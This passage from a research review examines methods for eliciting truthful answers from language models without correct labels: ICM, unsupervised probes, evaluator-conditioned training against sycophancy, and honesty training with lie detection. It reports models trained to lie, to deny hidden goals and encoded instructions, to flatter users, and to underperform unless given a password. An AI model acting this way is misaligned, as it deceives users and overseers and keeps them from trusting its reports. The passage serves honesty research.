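ICM matched training on correct labels on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did better than training on labels from individual human raters when the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. It also worked on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five people picked out the man's post 60% of the time. ICM and training on correct labels both reached 80%, and a model prompted with human labels did worse.

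The blog task partly answers Christiano's question, because the model's answers contained information that its potential labellers lacked. The researchers could grade those answers only because the bloggers had stated their gender. Pretraining text also contains many passages whose writers mention whether they are men or women, so the model had probably learned the distinction from explicit examples.

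ICM requires the model to already have the concept being labeled. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to label the better of two poems. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining connects good poems with the word "sun". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods as favoring labels that have a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. On this account, the supervision comes from the pretraining text.

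Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained with ICM instead of human labels. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a different reward model, which Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure approval and are weak evidence of whether the assistant would report facts that its evaluators couldn't check.

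### When truth isn't the most noticeable pattern

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on data where something other than truth stands out. The methods included CCS and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also tested probes trained on labelled easy questions about which number is larger. The models were versions of Llama 3.1.

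They added features unrelated to correctness, such as flattery, unusual punctuation or a change of tense, to solutions to GSM8K problems. The methods got worse at separating correct from incorrect solutions when the added feature was noticeable enough.

The same happened with naturally occurring features. The LIAR dataset contains political claims, which a method can sort by truth or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even though the prompt clearly specified truth. In a dataset of online comments, most methods identified the toxic comments, whether or not the prompt specified toxicity. One way of combining several probes avoided sorting by political leaning but failed on the comments.

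For a human simulator, the noticeable pattern would be what people believe. The experiment didn't test that pattern, but it shows that a method can miss the truth even when the prompt includes a request for it. The researchers could see the mistake on LIAR because fact-checkers had already graded the claims.

An unbalanced dataset can make the truth harder to detect. One of the methods sorts answers along the direction in which the activations vary most. A yes/no property that holds for a share p of the examples has a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half the solutions are correct but only about 0.01 when 99% are, so almost any other difference between the solutions could then contribute more variance than correctness does. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions from 0% to 100% and found that imbalance sometimes hurt performance. Developers looking for rare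 failures would usually have unbalanced data.

The researchers also mixed the mathematics with political opinion questions that have no correct answer. A good method should have been certain about the mathematics and given the political answers intermediate scores. Instead, the methods were often at least as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. The method that relabelled its own examples marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Some of the others had learned only to distinguish mathematics from politics, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to the artificial mixture.

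No method did reliably well on all three problems. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the full paper on this work, warns that without correct labels "failures could happen silently". A high score on GSM8K would not have revealed any of these failures. The tests left out ICM, methods that fine-tune the whole model, and the confidence term of Burns and colleagues, some of which might do better.

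### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments with its method of describing each evaluator in training and an ideal one in use.

In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 model was given a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and was asked whether the answer was correct. A number s described how much the evaluator favored agreement.

| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
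|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt included a label describing it. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who gave no credit for agreement, a value that did not appear in training. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels.

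In six of the nine training runs behind this average, the model learned to respond strongly to the label. In the other three, it went on agreeing with users much as it had before training. If those three stayed near the original model's 47.4%, the other six averaged about 9%. Developers could discard failed runs on addition problems, where they can check the answers, but not on questions whose answers they didn't know.

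The rewards also made the task easier than the problem it represents. If s was spread evenly over its range, it averaged 1, so a model without the label received the same average reward for accepting a wrong sum as for correcting it. With the label, correcting the user predictably brought a higher reward whenever s was below 1. Half of the model's training therefore already rewarded the truth, and the ideal evaluator required only modest extrapolation from the evaluators in that training. People who always miss a certain kind of bug provide no examples that reward reporting it. Developers would also have to know how their evaluators go wrong before they could describe those errors in a label.

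The other experiment concerned political writing. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on texts with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each text with its slant. They then asked for unbiased answers, using a label that had not appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of pairs of answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model, before fine-tuning, scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, so the paper treats these figures as evidence only of the direction of the effect, not its size.

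### Honesty training on unrelated questions

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to Christiano's original design in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. At Anthropic, they trained models to be honest in one kind of situation and tested them in others, without using any correct answers from the test situations. The training examples paired instructions to deceive with honest target replies. In one example, an assistant told to play down dangerous faults in cars admitted, when the user asked, that it had not been truthful about a grinding noise from the brakes.

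The tests covered five situations in which versions of Claude gave answers they had good reason to know were false:

- Ren and colleagues' MASK questions, which put pressure on a model to lie,
- multiple-choice questions from users who seemed to want the answer for a harmful purpose,
- questions about an encoded instruction that the model was following but had learned to deny,
- questions about a hidden goal that it had also learned to deny,
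- mathematics problems that it answered well only if the prompt contained a password.

On average, honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Further training on code, web text or ordinary instructions had much less effect, so the increase did not come simply from the models forgetting how to lie. The best combination reached about 80% or more on the first three tests. It did worst on the hidden goal, where honesty training produced honest answers 36% of the time and prompting alone 10%.

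Honesty therefore carried over from some questions to others, which makes this one of the more encouraging results. But most of these models lied because of pressure in the prompt or because the researchers had trained them to, not because they had learned to predict what a labeller would say. Some of the training examples also resembled the MASK questions. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, which are now well behind the strongest systems.

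The password test is the closest to the problem of imitation. The researchers had trained the model to imitate the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 when given the password and the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 otherwise. The best method recovered 58% of the model's performance with the password. As with Alice and Bob, part of the training had rewarded the better answers. Wang and colleagues say it is less clear in this test that the wrong answers are lies, because the model might believe them when it doesn't have the password.

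Wang and colleagues also tried to give the model a separate honest persona, which it would adopt when the prompt contained a special marker. In their tests, the persona did no better than ordinary honesty training and still sometimes lied. *Split Personality Training* (2026) develops a similar idea, in which a persona trained into the model reports on the model's internal states.

The researchers detected lies well by quoting a model's statements back to it and asking whether they contained anything false. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and honesty training and prompting raised it to 0.88. More elaborate methods, including probes, did worse. The question works because these models had learned to lie on certain topics but not to defend the lie when asked in a different way. It would probably not catch a human simulator, which would again predict what the evaluator would say. An evaluator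 who had believed the earlier answer would say it was true.
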